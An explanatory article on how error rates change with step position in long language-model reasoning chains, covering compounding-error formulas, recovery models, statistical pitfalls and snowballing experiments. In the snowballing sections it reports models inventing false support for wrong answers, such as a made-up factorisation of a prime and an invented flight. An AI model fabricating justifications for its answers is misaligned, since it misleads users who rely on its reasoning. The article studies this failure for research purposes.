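# Position-dependent reliability of steps within long model reasoning chains

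## What it means for reliability to depend on a step's position

A large language model tackles a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, sometimes hundreds of them, before its answer. Reliability depends on position if later steps are more or less likely to be correct than earlier ones. Even if all steps are equally reliable, a long run fails more often than a short one because it has more steps that can go wrong. If later steps are also less reliable, long runs fail even more often, and anyone supervising one should check its later part most closely.

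Reliability means succeeding every time, which is stricter than having a good average. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related variants of a prompt. Multiplication alone could account for much of that drop, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Unlike those attempts, the steps of a chain are not independent, because of how a model produces text.

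### How a model writes a chain

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

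The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the user's question and the model's own words. In ordinary generation, the model also can't delete what it has written. It can later write "that was wrong", but the wrong line stays in the text it continues from.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other, and a chain of thought is an attempt to do this in writing. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write long chains, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of chain that led to a reward more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so training does not directly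 reward the correctness of each step, and a chain that contains a mistake and a later correction can receive the same reward as a flawless one.

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run a command, open a web page or edit a file. The surrounding software adds the result of each action to the text that the model reads next. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run.

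What counts as a step varies between studies and may be a sentence, a calculation, an update to a running total or an agent's action. An error rate of 1% per step is poor if a step is one addition and impressive if it is an hour's worth of programming, so per-step figures from different studies are rarely comparable. Researchers also measure position differently. Some number the steps from the start, while others measure how far through the chain a step lies. A step 90% of the way through is step 9 in a 10-step chain and step 270 in a 300-step chain.

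### An example chain and what can go wrong in it

Take this question. A bakery has 48 rolls. It sells 14 in the morning, bakes two trays of 12 at noon and sells half its stock in the afternoon. How many boxes of six can it fill with the rest? A correct chain has five steps:

1. 48 − 14 = 34
2. 2 × 12 = 24
3. 34 + 24 = 58
4. 58 ÷ 2 = 29
5. 29 ÷ 6 gives 4 full boxes, with 5 rolls over

An error is any step that is false or does not follow from the question and the steps before it. Suppose the model writes 36 in step 1, then gets 60 in step 3, 30 in step 4 and an answer of 5 boxes. The answer is wrong, but only step 1 is faulty, since each of the other steps is correct given what came before.

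A hallucination is a claim that reads fluently but has no basis in the input or in fact. If the model writes that one of the two trays burned, it gets 46 rolls, then 23, then 3 boxes. The arithmetic is correct, so the error can be found only by checking the claim against the question, which mentions no burning. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview for engineers, defines grounding as the support that supplied evidence gives to an answer's factual claims, and recommends testing it separately from fluency. A hallucination is thus a kind of error, but many errors, like the slip in subtraction, are not usually called hallucinations.

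Input drift can occur without any false statement. Suppose the model carries out steps 1 to 4 correctly and then gives 29 as its answer. Every line is true, but the model has stopped taking the boxes into account. One such miss could be an isolated error. Drift is a trend in which later steps depend less and less on the question, image or instructions the model received. It becomes more plausible when thousands of tokens lie between the question and the current step. To establish drift, a researcher has to show that changing the input affects late steps less than early ones.

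### Hazard, step accuracy and harm

"Are later steps less reliable?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ for the same model on the same task.

The hazard at step k is the probability that a run goes wrong at step k, given that it has not gone wrong before. "Going wrong" usually means making a first error in a chain of thought, and often means failing the task for good in an agent's trajectory.

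Step accuracy at position k is the share of steps at that position that are correct given what came before. It includes steps from runs that have already gone wrong. In the bakery chain that began with 36, the last three steps all count as accurate.

The hazard can stay constant while step accuracy falls. Suppose, for example, that a model errs on 2% of steps while its chain is clean and on 10% once the chain contains an error, a pattern researchers call self-conditioning. The hazard is then 2% at every position, but step accuracy falls from 98% at step 1 to about 95% at step 21 and 93% at step 51, because a growing share of runs already contain an error. Researchers could therefore correctly report that reliability depends on position or that it doesn't, depending on which measure they use.

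Counting the first errors at each step produces yet another curve. With the same flat hazard of 2%, 20 runs in 1,000 make their first error at step 1. Only about 364 runs are still error-free after 50 steps (1,000 × 0.98^50), so about 7 make their first error at step 51. A bar chart of first errors would be tallest at the start of the chain, even though every step is equally hard. Dividing each bar by the number of runs that were error-free before that step gives the hazard.

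Harm is how much an error at step k lowers the chance of a correct final answer, compared with getting step k right after the same earlier steps. In the bakery chain, writing 36 instead of 34 in step 1 makes the final answer wrong, but writing 28 instead of 29 in step 4 does not, since 28 rolls also fill four boxes. Early errors are not necessarily worse, because although they can affect more later steps, they also leave the model more steps in which to notice the mistake and recover. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

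The harm an error does to the final answer is also hard to measure from ordinary runs. Models make more errors on hard problems, where they also get more final answers wrong for other reasons. A simple comparison of chains with and without an error at step k would therefore attribute to the error some wrong answers caused by the problem's difficulty. A cleaner method is to make two copies of a chain, put an error into one and let the model continue from both.

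### How a mix of easy and hard problems misleads

The same problem affects the hazard and can reverse its apparent trend. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, half on easy problems with a constant 1% chance of error at each step, and half on hard problems with a constant 10% chance.

| Step | Easy runs still clean | Hard runs still clean | Hazard over all clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
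| 11 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% |
| 21 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% |
| 51 | 303 | 3 | 1.1% |

The improvement in the last column comes from hard runs failing early and dropping out, not from the model becoming more reliable as it goes along. By step 21, hard runs make up 13% of the clean runs instead of half. Medical statisticians see the same effect in groups of patients. The frailest die first, so the group's death rate can fall even if no patient's own risk does.

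The mixture of easy and hard problems can even hide a real decline in reliability. If each problem's error rate doubles linearly between step 1 and step 21, from 1% to 2% for the easy problems and from 10% to 20% for the hard ones, the hazard over all clean runs still falls from 5.5% to about 2.9%.

Step accuracy can be distorted in the opposite direction. Suppose the easy problems take 10 steps and the hard ones 40, with the original error rates of 1% and 10%, and we count every step, including those after an error. Errors make up 5.5% of steps at positions 1 to 10 and 10% of steps from position 11 onwards, because only the hard problems have more than 10 steps. The model therefore appears to become less reliable at later positions, although its error rate on each kind of problem is again constant.

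So a pooled curve, whether it rises or falls, is weak evidence about what happens inside a run. Stronger evidence comes from tasks designed so that every step is equally difficult, or from many runs on the same problem. A statistical model that gives each problem its own error rate can also help, although its results depend on assumptions about how those rates are distributed.

### Why the date of a study matters

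Even a well-designed study measures particular models, and models change fast. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published in November 2026, Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its size in September 2026 with the original. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

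Several of the 50 findings bear on long chains, including the difficulty of finding facts in the middle of a long context. In a test by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models* still lists among its examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance could drop by more than 20% depending on where the answer appeared in the supplied documents. Queen and Zou class this failure as expired. Models still have trouble, though less than before, with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation and with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it has expired. That doesn't show whether snowballing persists, because snowballing is a different fault, in which a model supports its own earlier false claim with further false claims. Five of the nine findings about reasoning have expired. One of them, the habit of reasoning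 at excessive length about simple arithmetic, lasted only about six weeks after publication, according to Gubailovsky (2026) in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian press report on the retest.

These percentages don't apply to every older paper. Queen and Zou chose well-known findings, and a finding can expire on their fitted trend while some individual models still show the full effect. The findings that expired were mostly capability failures, while those that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement. A model's error rate at step 20 looks much more like a capability failure. Queen and Zou also repeated each test in its original form, so a failure that has vanished at the original length may still occur in a chain ten times as long.

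A paper's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its evidence. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, includes one study whose newest model was about three weeks old at publication and another that used a model family about 639 days old. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Once a developer withdraws a model, outside researchers can't generate new chains from it to check a claim about the reliability of its fortieth step. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 41.6% of 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers concerned a model whose retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication.

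The arithmetic of clean and failed runs holds for any model, but experimental results can become outdated as models are replaced. *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (Reiter, 2026) gives most weight to behaviour that all the tested models share, because such behaviour may be generic, whereas a ranking of obsolete systems is of little use. By that standard, a position effect that recurs across developers and model generations is more useful than even a precisely measured error rate for a single model.

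## Mathematical models of how errors add up

Suppose each step of a chain is correct with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, and a single error makes the final result wrong. The probabilities multiply, so a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, one of 100 steps 37%, and one of 500 steps less than 1%.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the current kind of language model is a dead end because the probability of a correct answer falls with each token. His Harvard lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), show all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Every token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun calls autoregressive models, which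 produce each token from the ones before it, "doomed", and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### The horizon formula

How long can a chain be before its chance of success falls to some level s? Setting pᴴ = s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from assumptions like LeCun's, which it adopts only for the derivation.

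| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 10 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 105 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. A defender of LeCun quoted in the essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* finds this discouraging, since even halving the error rate only doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues find it encouraging because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, which looks negligible on a test of single steps, makes the horizon ten times as long. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about how many more times developers can halve the error rate, which the formula doesn't predict.

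The formula has two testable consequences. Success plotted on a logarithmic scale against length should form a straight line. The 50% horizon should also be 6.6 times the 90% horizon for every model, because p cancels out of the ratio. A clearly different ratio, measured on steps of equal difficulty, would rule the formula out.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error probability is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error.

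Independence matters less than it seems to. The chance of getting through n steps without any error is always

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where hₖ is the hazard (the chance of a first error) at step k. Like the product for the tokens of a passage, this holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. If the hazard is e at every step, exactly (1 − e)ⁿ of chains are error-free, whatever happens in the others.

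If the hazard starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, about 17% of chains get through 50 steps without an error, compared with about 60% at a constant 1%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes such a linear rise for tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state.

### What recovery changes

The assumption that a model never recovers does most of the work in LeCun's argument. To relax it, let a chain be either on track or off track at each step. A chain that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If q is the share of chains on track at one step, the share at the next is

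q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × r

The share of chains on track, q, stops changing when as many chains go wrong as return, which happens at q = r/(e + r). With e = 0.02 and r = 0.2, q is 0.2/0.22, or about 91%. Averages give the same figure, since a chain runs for about 50 steps before it goes wrong and then takes about five to return, so it is on track for 50 of every 55 steps.

| Steps | Chains with no error so far | Chains on track |
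|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 91% |
| 100 | 13% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 91% |

Without recovery, the two columns would be identical. With recovery, 78% of chains at step 100 have made at least one error but are on track. The long-run share of chains on track depends on the ratio of the error rate to the recovery rate, so a model with the same error rate but r = 0.02 would have a long-run share of 50%.

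This result holds only if every error can be repaired. Suppose one error in 20 is permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. The share of chains on track then falls exponentially again, but it halves about every 760 steps, compared with every 34 steps when no error can be repaired. Exponential decay can therefore describe very long runs even if LeCun's formula, with e set to the rate of all visible mistakes, greatly overestimates how fast the share falls.

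Models do sometimes recover from errors. A commenter on the *Contra LeCun* essay points to inner monologue, an early name for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error rises and then falls in such cases, whereas under (1 − e)ⁿ it can only rise.

LeCun's formula can survive this objection only if e is read narrowly, as the probability that a token rules out every continuation that ends in a correct answer. A model that can write "that was wrong" can nearly always still reach a correct answer, so almost no token rules one out before the model commits to its answer. On that reading, e can't be estimated by counting mistakes, and there is little reason to expect it to be the same at every token.

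LeCun's defender in the essay has a better reply, which is that a model trained to imitate human text sees few examples of its own kinds of mistake being corrected. In a chess commentary, it may wrongly write that the queen was captured and then continue as if that were true. Training on a large enough collection of corrected model errors would solve the problem, but the defender thought such a collection would probably never exist. Reinforcement learning has since weakened this objection, because it trains models on their own attempts, including their mistakes.

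Another version of the argument in the same discussion does not use (1 − e)ⁿ. If a model's token probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, a long passage by the model becomes exponentially less typical of human text as it grows, so the model must work from text increasingly unlike its training data. That is true, but untypical text can still be correct. Suppose human writers choose "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, while a model chooses each half the time. After 100 such choices, a typical passage by the model is almost 60 times less probable, by the human frequencies, than a typical human one, yet it contains no mistake. The argument also assumes that models handle unfamiliar text badly, and only experiments can show whether they do.

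Miranda proposes fitting both the formula without recovery and the two-state chain to curves of success against length for models that work with a verifier. A verifier such as the proof checker Lean rejects invalid steps, so the model can go back and try again. If reasoning chains that go off track almost never recover, the recovery model is wrong. A flattening curve wouldn't confirm the model, because pooling easy and hard problems also flattens the curve. Researchers would need to see individual chains go wrong and then recover.

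### Correlated errors

If a chain has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of error, and the errors are independent, then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of runs are error-free. If the errors coincide completely, so that a run gets either all ten steps right or all ten wrong, 90% of runs are error-free. Both cases average one error per run, but in the second, all the errors fall in a tenth of the runs. At the opposite extreme, every run contains exactly one error, so none is error-free.

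Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models as agents on 396 tasks and concluded in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They attribute this to positive correlation between errors. If each step fails with probability ε and the correlation is ρ, they write, a task of T steps fails with probability of at least the order of ε × exp(ρT), which they call "exponentially worse" than with independence.

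This can't be right as a general statement, because ε × exp(ρT) grows without limit while a probability stops at 1. The derivation in their appendix goes wrong at an identifiable point. Khanal and colleagues correctly show that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. They then infer that the chance of an error-free run is at most

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

where ρε² stands for the covariance between two steps. A larger variance around the same average doesn't imply this. It often means more runs with many errors and also more with none. In the ten-step example with coinciding errors, the covariance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 and the formula allows at most 0.6% of runs to be error-free. The true figure is 90%. Positive correlation between pairs of steps doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the result also depends on how larger groups of errors coincide, but it doesn't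 imply the claimed harm.

Khanal and colleagues also describe a more plausible mechanism, in which a confused agent tends to stay confused. This differs from the earlier claim because the average error rate is no longer fixed. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of failing until the first error and a 50% chance after it. Over ten steps, 35% of runs are still error-free, as before, because what happens after a first error can't affect runs that never had one. But the average error rate rises to 24%, and independent steps with that rate would leave only 6% of runs error-free.

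Errors that lead to more errors make recovery harder, which lowers r in the two-state chain. At worst, r falls to zero and the chain reduces to the simple formula (1 − e)ⁿ. For a given hazard on clean runs, that formula is therefore a lower bound on success. Self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues measured in a running-sum task, can't push success below this bound alone. Success below it means that the hazard rises with length, that longer tasks have harder steps, or that flaws too small to count as errors are making later steps worse.

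The agent data give the correlation claim little support either. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Khanal and colleagues treat long tasks as about four times as long as short ones, which predicts 0.758⁴ = 33%, and the model completed only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts, some only slightly and others by a wide margin. Mistral 24B completed 62.6% of the long tasks, compared with a predicted 30%. Average success was also slightly higher on the very long tasks (52.1%) than on the long ones (50.5%). Khanal and colleagues grouped the tasks by the time people need for them, so a longer task may have harder steps, or hardly more steps than a shorter one.

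### If only a few tokens matter

LeCun's argument gives every token the same chance of ruining an answer. In the bakery problem, a model could phrase the sentences around the sums in countless ways, and only a handful of numbers and operations would determine the result. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a formula on this observation. Of n tokens, k are decisive and have error rate e₁, while the rest have a much lower rate e₂:

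P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The result then depends on how k grows as the text gets longer. The table below assumes 10 decisive tokens in the first 100, a 1% error rate on each decisive token, and no errors elsewhere.

| How k grows | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| With the square root of n | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| With the logarithm of n | 90% | 86% | 82% |
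| Not at all beyond 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of decisive tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, or to stop growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. Their evidence suggests only that decisive tokens are a small share of the text. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, and experiments in which changing 5% to 10% of well-chosen tokens reversed a model's decision. If the share of decisive tokens stays constant as the text gets longer, k grows in proportion to n and the chance of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly.

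Errors on ordinary tokens also matter. If each token has a 0.01% chance of a fatal error, the chance of success over 10,000 tokens falls to about 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the error rate on ordinary tokens approaches zero as context accumulates, but they acknowledge that no one has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

They also point to majority voting, which means sampling several chains and taking the most common answer. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by 17.9 percentage points. This gain is compatible with uniform compounding, though they think otherwise. Even if every token is equally likely to be wrong, voting helps whenever the correct chains agree on one answer and the faulty chains give many different ones.

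The decisive-token argument is strongest for essays and explanations, where much of the wording can vary without making the answer wrong. It barely applies to a task such as keeping a running total over 1,000 entries, where every entry requires a decision. It also doesn't change the pⁿ formula when n counts steps that must all be right. Researchers could test the argument by counting the decisive tokens in answers of increasing length to comparable problems. If the count grew in proportion to length, the argument would fail.

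### Bounds from Markov chains and information theory

The formulas so far give a single predicted success rate. Two recent works try instead to prove limits on it. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis that shares its title with the paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu, treats a chain of thought as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. States are either correct or erroneous, and ε is the highest probability of moving from any correct state to an erroneous one. The thesis proves that a chain of n steps gives a wrong answer with probability at most

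1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.05, the upper limit on the failure rate is 23% for 5 steps, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Guaranteeing at most 10% failures allows only two steps. LeCun uses the same expression, but here it is only an upper limit, and recovery may keep the actual failure rate well below it. The proof doesn't require errors to be independent, only that the chance of error never exceeds ε when all earlier steps are correct. An error rate above ε at some late position would break that assumption.

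Guo also shows that, for some problem, the failure rate is at least 1 − (1 − ε/2)ⁿ minus a small correction. This lower bound is roughly 39% for 20 steps at ε = 0.05 with 1,000 possible answers. We can infer little about typical problems from it, since it is only shown to hold for some problem. The bound also has to assume that errors last, because it fails for chains that recover. For the two-state chain with e = 0.02 and r = 0.2, it would put the failure rate above 99% after 500 steps, while the actual rate settles at 9%.

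The thesis reports that the error formula holds within 5% in simulations where n × ε is below 1. The simulations assumed that each step was correct with probability 1 − ε, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence that language models behave this way.

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) models a different cause of failure, the limited information a model's output can carry. A multi-hop question, such as one asking for the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the author of a given book, requires several linked facts. The paper compares the information a question demands, β bits, with the information the output can carry, C bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to the chance of error, then limits accuracy. If all possible answers are equally likely, accuracy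 is at most (C + 1)/β, or 100% where that ratio exceeds 1.

To apply this, they assume that demand grows with the number of hops h and the length L of the supplied text:

β = β₀ + α × L × γʰ⁻¹

With the illustrative values C = 200, β₀ = 10, α × L = 50 and γ = 2, demand is 60 bits for one hop, 110 for two, 210 for three and 410 for four, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%, 100%, 96% and 49%. Wan and colleagues call this sudden drop an accuracy cliff. If errors instead accumulate with p = 0.84 per hop, accuracy also ends near 50% after four hops, but it falls gradually, from 84% after one hop to 71%, 59% and then 50%.

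The inequality is sound, but the cliff comes from the assumed formula for β. Wan and colleagues define β as the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the supplied text. If the text determines the answer, that uncertainty is zero, however many hops the question needs. Even with a million equally likely answers, it is only about 20 bits. Their β is better understood as a measure of difficulty, and the theorem doesn't establish how difficulty should grow with hops.

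Wan and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using synthetic questions with one to four hops and varying amounts of distracting text. They report that accuracy closely followed the predicted curves. Because the theory doesn't fix the values of α, β₀ or γ, a good fit is weaker support than a prediction made in advance. A steady loss of accuracy from the first hop onwards, even with short texts, would be evidence for accumulating errors and against the capacity explanation. Wan and colleagues also propose accumulating errors as a second cause of failure.

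## Experiments on false statements that lead to more false statements

Snowballing is an extreme case of errors leading to more errors. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named it and showed that a model can support a wrong answer with claims it identifies as false when asked about them separately.

### Committing to an answer before working it out

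Zhang and colleagues built three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? (The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (Always no.)
- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a route from this city to that one? (Always no.)

Justifying a wrong answer to any of these questions requires a false claim that is easy to check, such as a factorisation of a prime or a flight that isn't on the list.

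People usually say yes or no before they explain, and models trained on human text do the same. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) began with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7%, so they had to compute the answer while generating a single token. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal implies that transformers, the networks behind these models, can't do this for large enough route-finding or primality problems if standard conjectures about computational complexity hold. Because 9,677 is prime, any explanation that supports an initial "No" must contain something false. GPT-4 wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677, but in a separate session it answered that 13 was not a factor.

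| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims recognised separately | Wrong answers when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 68% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 75% | 93% | 7% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87% | 74% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82% | 97% | 28% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88% | 94% | 4% |

On average ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. (Zhang and colleagues give 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but their counts, 98 of 153, come to 64%, which would lower its average to 66%.)

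The error rates are a poor measure of general ability. Random guessing would get half the answers right, so GPT-4's 83% average error rate means that it leaned towards "no" on primes and "yes" on the other two sets, which were always the wrong answers. The recognition test has a similar problem. All the claims the models had to check were false, so a tendency to answer "no" would have raised their scores. ChatGPT's 37% score on primes shows that it didn't simply reject everything, but including an equal number of true claims would have made the test more convincing.

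Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing still accounted for most of the remaining errors. GPT-4 recognised the false claim in 55 of its 58 wrong answers. ChatGPT did so in 123 of 139 wrong answers on flights and neither of two on primes, or 87% overall. Its average is only 44% because flights and primes are weighted equally. In one of these chains, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then made up the third.

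The total number of snowballed answers nevertheless fell, from 1,086 of 1,500 to 55 for GPT-4. Reasoning models write their chain before the answer by default, so they mostly avoid the error that Zhang and colleagues induced, but they can still commit too early to an intermediate claim.

### The same error in the model's words or the user's

Asking about a claim in a new session changes several things at once, including the wording and the surrounding text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) kept the wording fixed and put the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Across 14 non-reasoning models, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own turn, a gap the paper calls the "blind spot". At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in the user's message would correct about 28% of the same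 errors in its own turn.

Appending the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct these errors but didn't do so without the prompt. Tsui traces this to training data. Words that signal a correction are almost absent from ordinary instruction-tuning sets but common in chains written by reasoning models.

The models could fix these planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's text, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues found much higher recognition rates, partly because they required models only to reject one isolated claim, while Tsui required a correct final answer. The gap still suggests that many ordinary errors persist because the model can't do better. The questions about primes and flights were unusual because they were very hard to answer in one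 token but easy to check afterwards.

### Whether snowballing grows with model size

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and reasoning mode off. A Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. The relative risk is the share of unsupported claims among those that follow an unsupported claim, divided by the share among those that follow a supported one.

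| Answers | Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6B | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 21 |
| All | 1.7B | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 40 |
| All | 4B | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 42 |
| All | 8B | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 42 |
| Mixed | 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Mixed | 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Mixed | 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
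| Mixed | 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

Relative risk rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but much of the rise is arithmetic. The smallest model's relative risk can't exceed 1.35 (100% divided by 74%), because 74% of its claims are unsupported even after a supported one. The difference in percentage points hardly changes from 1.7B upwards. The larger models also make fewer unsupported claims, both after supported claims and after unsupported ones.

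The "mixed" rows control for topic difficulty. If a model knows nothing about an obscure person, most of its claims will be unsupported, so unsupported claims will follow one another even if none influences the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation using only answers with at least one supported and one unsupported claim, since a supported claim shows that the model knew something about the topic. The relative risk fell considerably but stayed above 1.

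This control removes only the extreme cases. Suppose half the mixed answers are on topics where 15% of claims are unsupported, the other half are on topics where 59% are, and no claim affects any other. Then 50% of claims that follow an unsupported claim would also be unsupported, compared with 29% of those that follow a supported one. These figures match the 8B model's, so differences in difficulty between topics could account for its whole relative risk of 1.71. Neighbouring claims may also come from the same sentence or concern the same poorly known period of someone's life.

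The restriction also creates a bias in the opposite direction for short answers. A two-claim answer counts as mixed only if exactly one claim is unsupported, so an unsupported claim can never follow another. Shuffling the claims within each answer many times and comparing the real order with the shuffled ones would address both problems. Any excess clustering of unsupported claims in the real order couldn't come from differences between answers, although it could still come from related claims appearing close together.

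Chakrabarti also tested an intervention to prevent the second of two consecutive unsupported claims. A larger model ran alongside the smaller one and, between the two claims, made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the models disagreed by an unusual amount. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was unsupported, so generating it again without the intervention would also have prevented some of them. Going by the table, the 8B model would succeed about half the time on a fresh attempt, while the intervention succeeded in 33% to 39% of cases.

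Applying the method to the rest of an answer gives better evidence. This reduced the share of unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, while the opposite adjustment didn't help in four of the six models, so the choice of tokens after an error seems to matter. Neither experiment tested whether the first false claim caused the later ones, because both left that claim in the text.

### When a model runs out of facts it knows

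Unsupported claims also become more common towards the end of an answer. Chakrabarti estimates that, on one set of prompts, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start and that the share was about 2.5 times as high by the end.

Even if each claim's effect on the next is entirely causal, it can't explain such a long decline. The mixed row for the 8B model corresponds to a two-state chain with e = 0.29 and r = 0.50. With each claim, the gap between the error rate and its long-run value shrinks to 1 − 0.29 − 0.50 = 0.21 of its previous size. Less than 1% of the gap is left after three claims, so errors would become more common over the first few claims and then level off.

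A simpler explanation is that a model first states the facts it can recall most reliably and has to use less certain ones as the answer gets longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation against two others in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies of 183 people written by GPT-4o. When they raised the requested length from 100 to 500 words, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%.

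The first test for error propagation measured whether errors cluster within an answer. The correlation between an error in one claim and an error in the next was about 0.1, and close to zero for claims further apart. This calculation subtracts each answer's average error rate, so it handles differences in topic difficulty better than the mixed-answer control does. The comparable figure for Qwen3-8B in mixed answers is 0.21, though the models and prompts differ.

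They then changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue from either version. The change lowered the accuracy of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the accuracy of the second fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, accuracy was slightly higher with the false opening (91.2% compared with 90.8%). This tests causation directly, but the model could easily avoid further errors because an actor's wrong birthday has little bearing on which films they made. A false claim that a number isn't prime, by contrast, forces the model to invent a factor.

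The second alternative explanation was that a long context itself lowers accuracy. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for a section on a person's early life followed by 200 words on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the second, which went from 92.50% to 92.26%.

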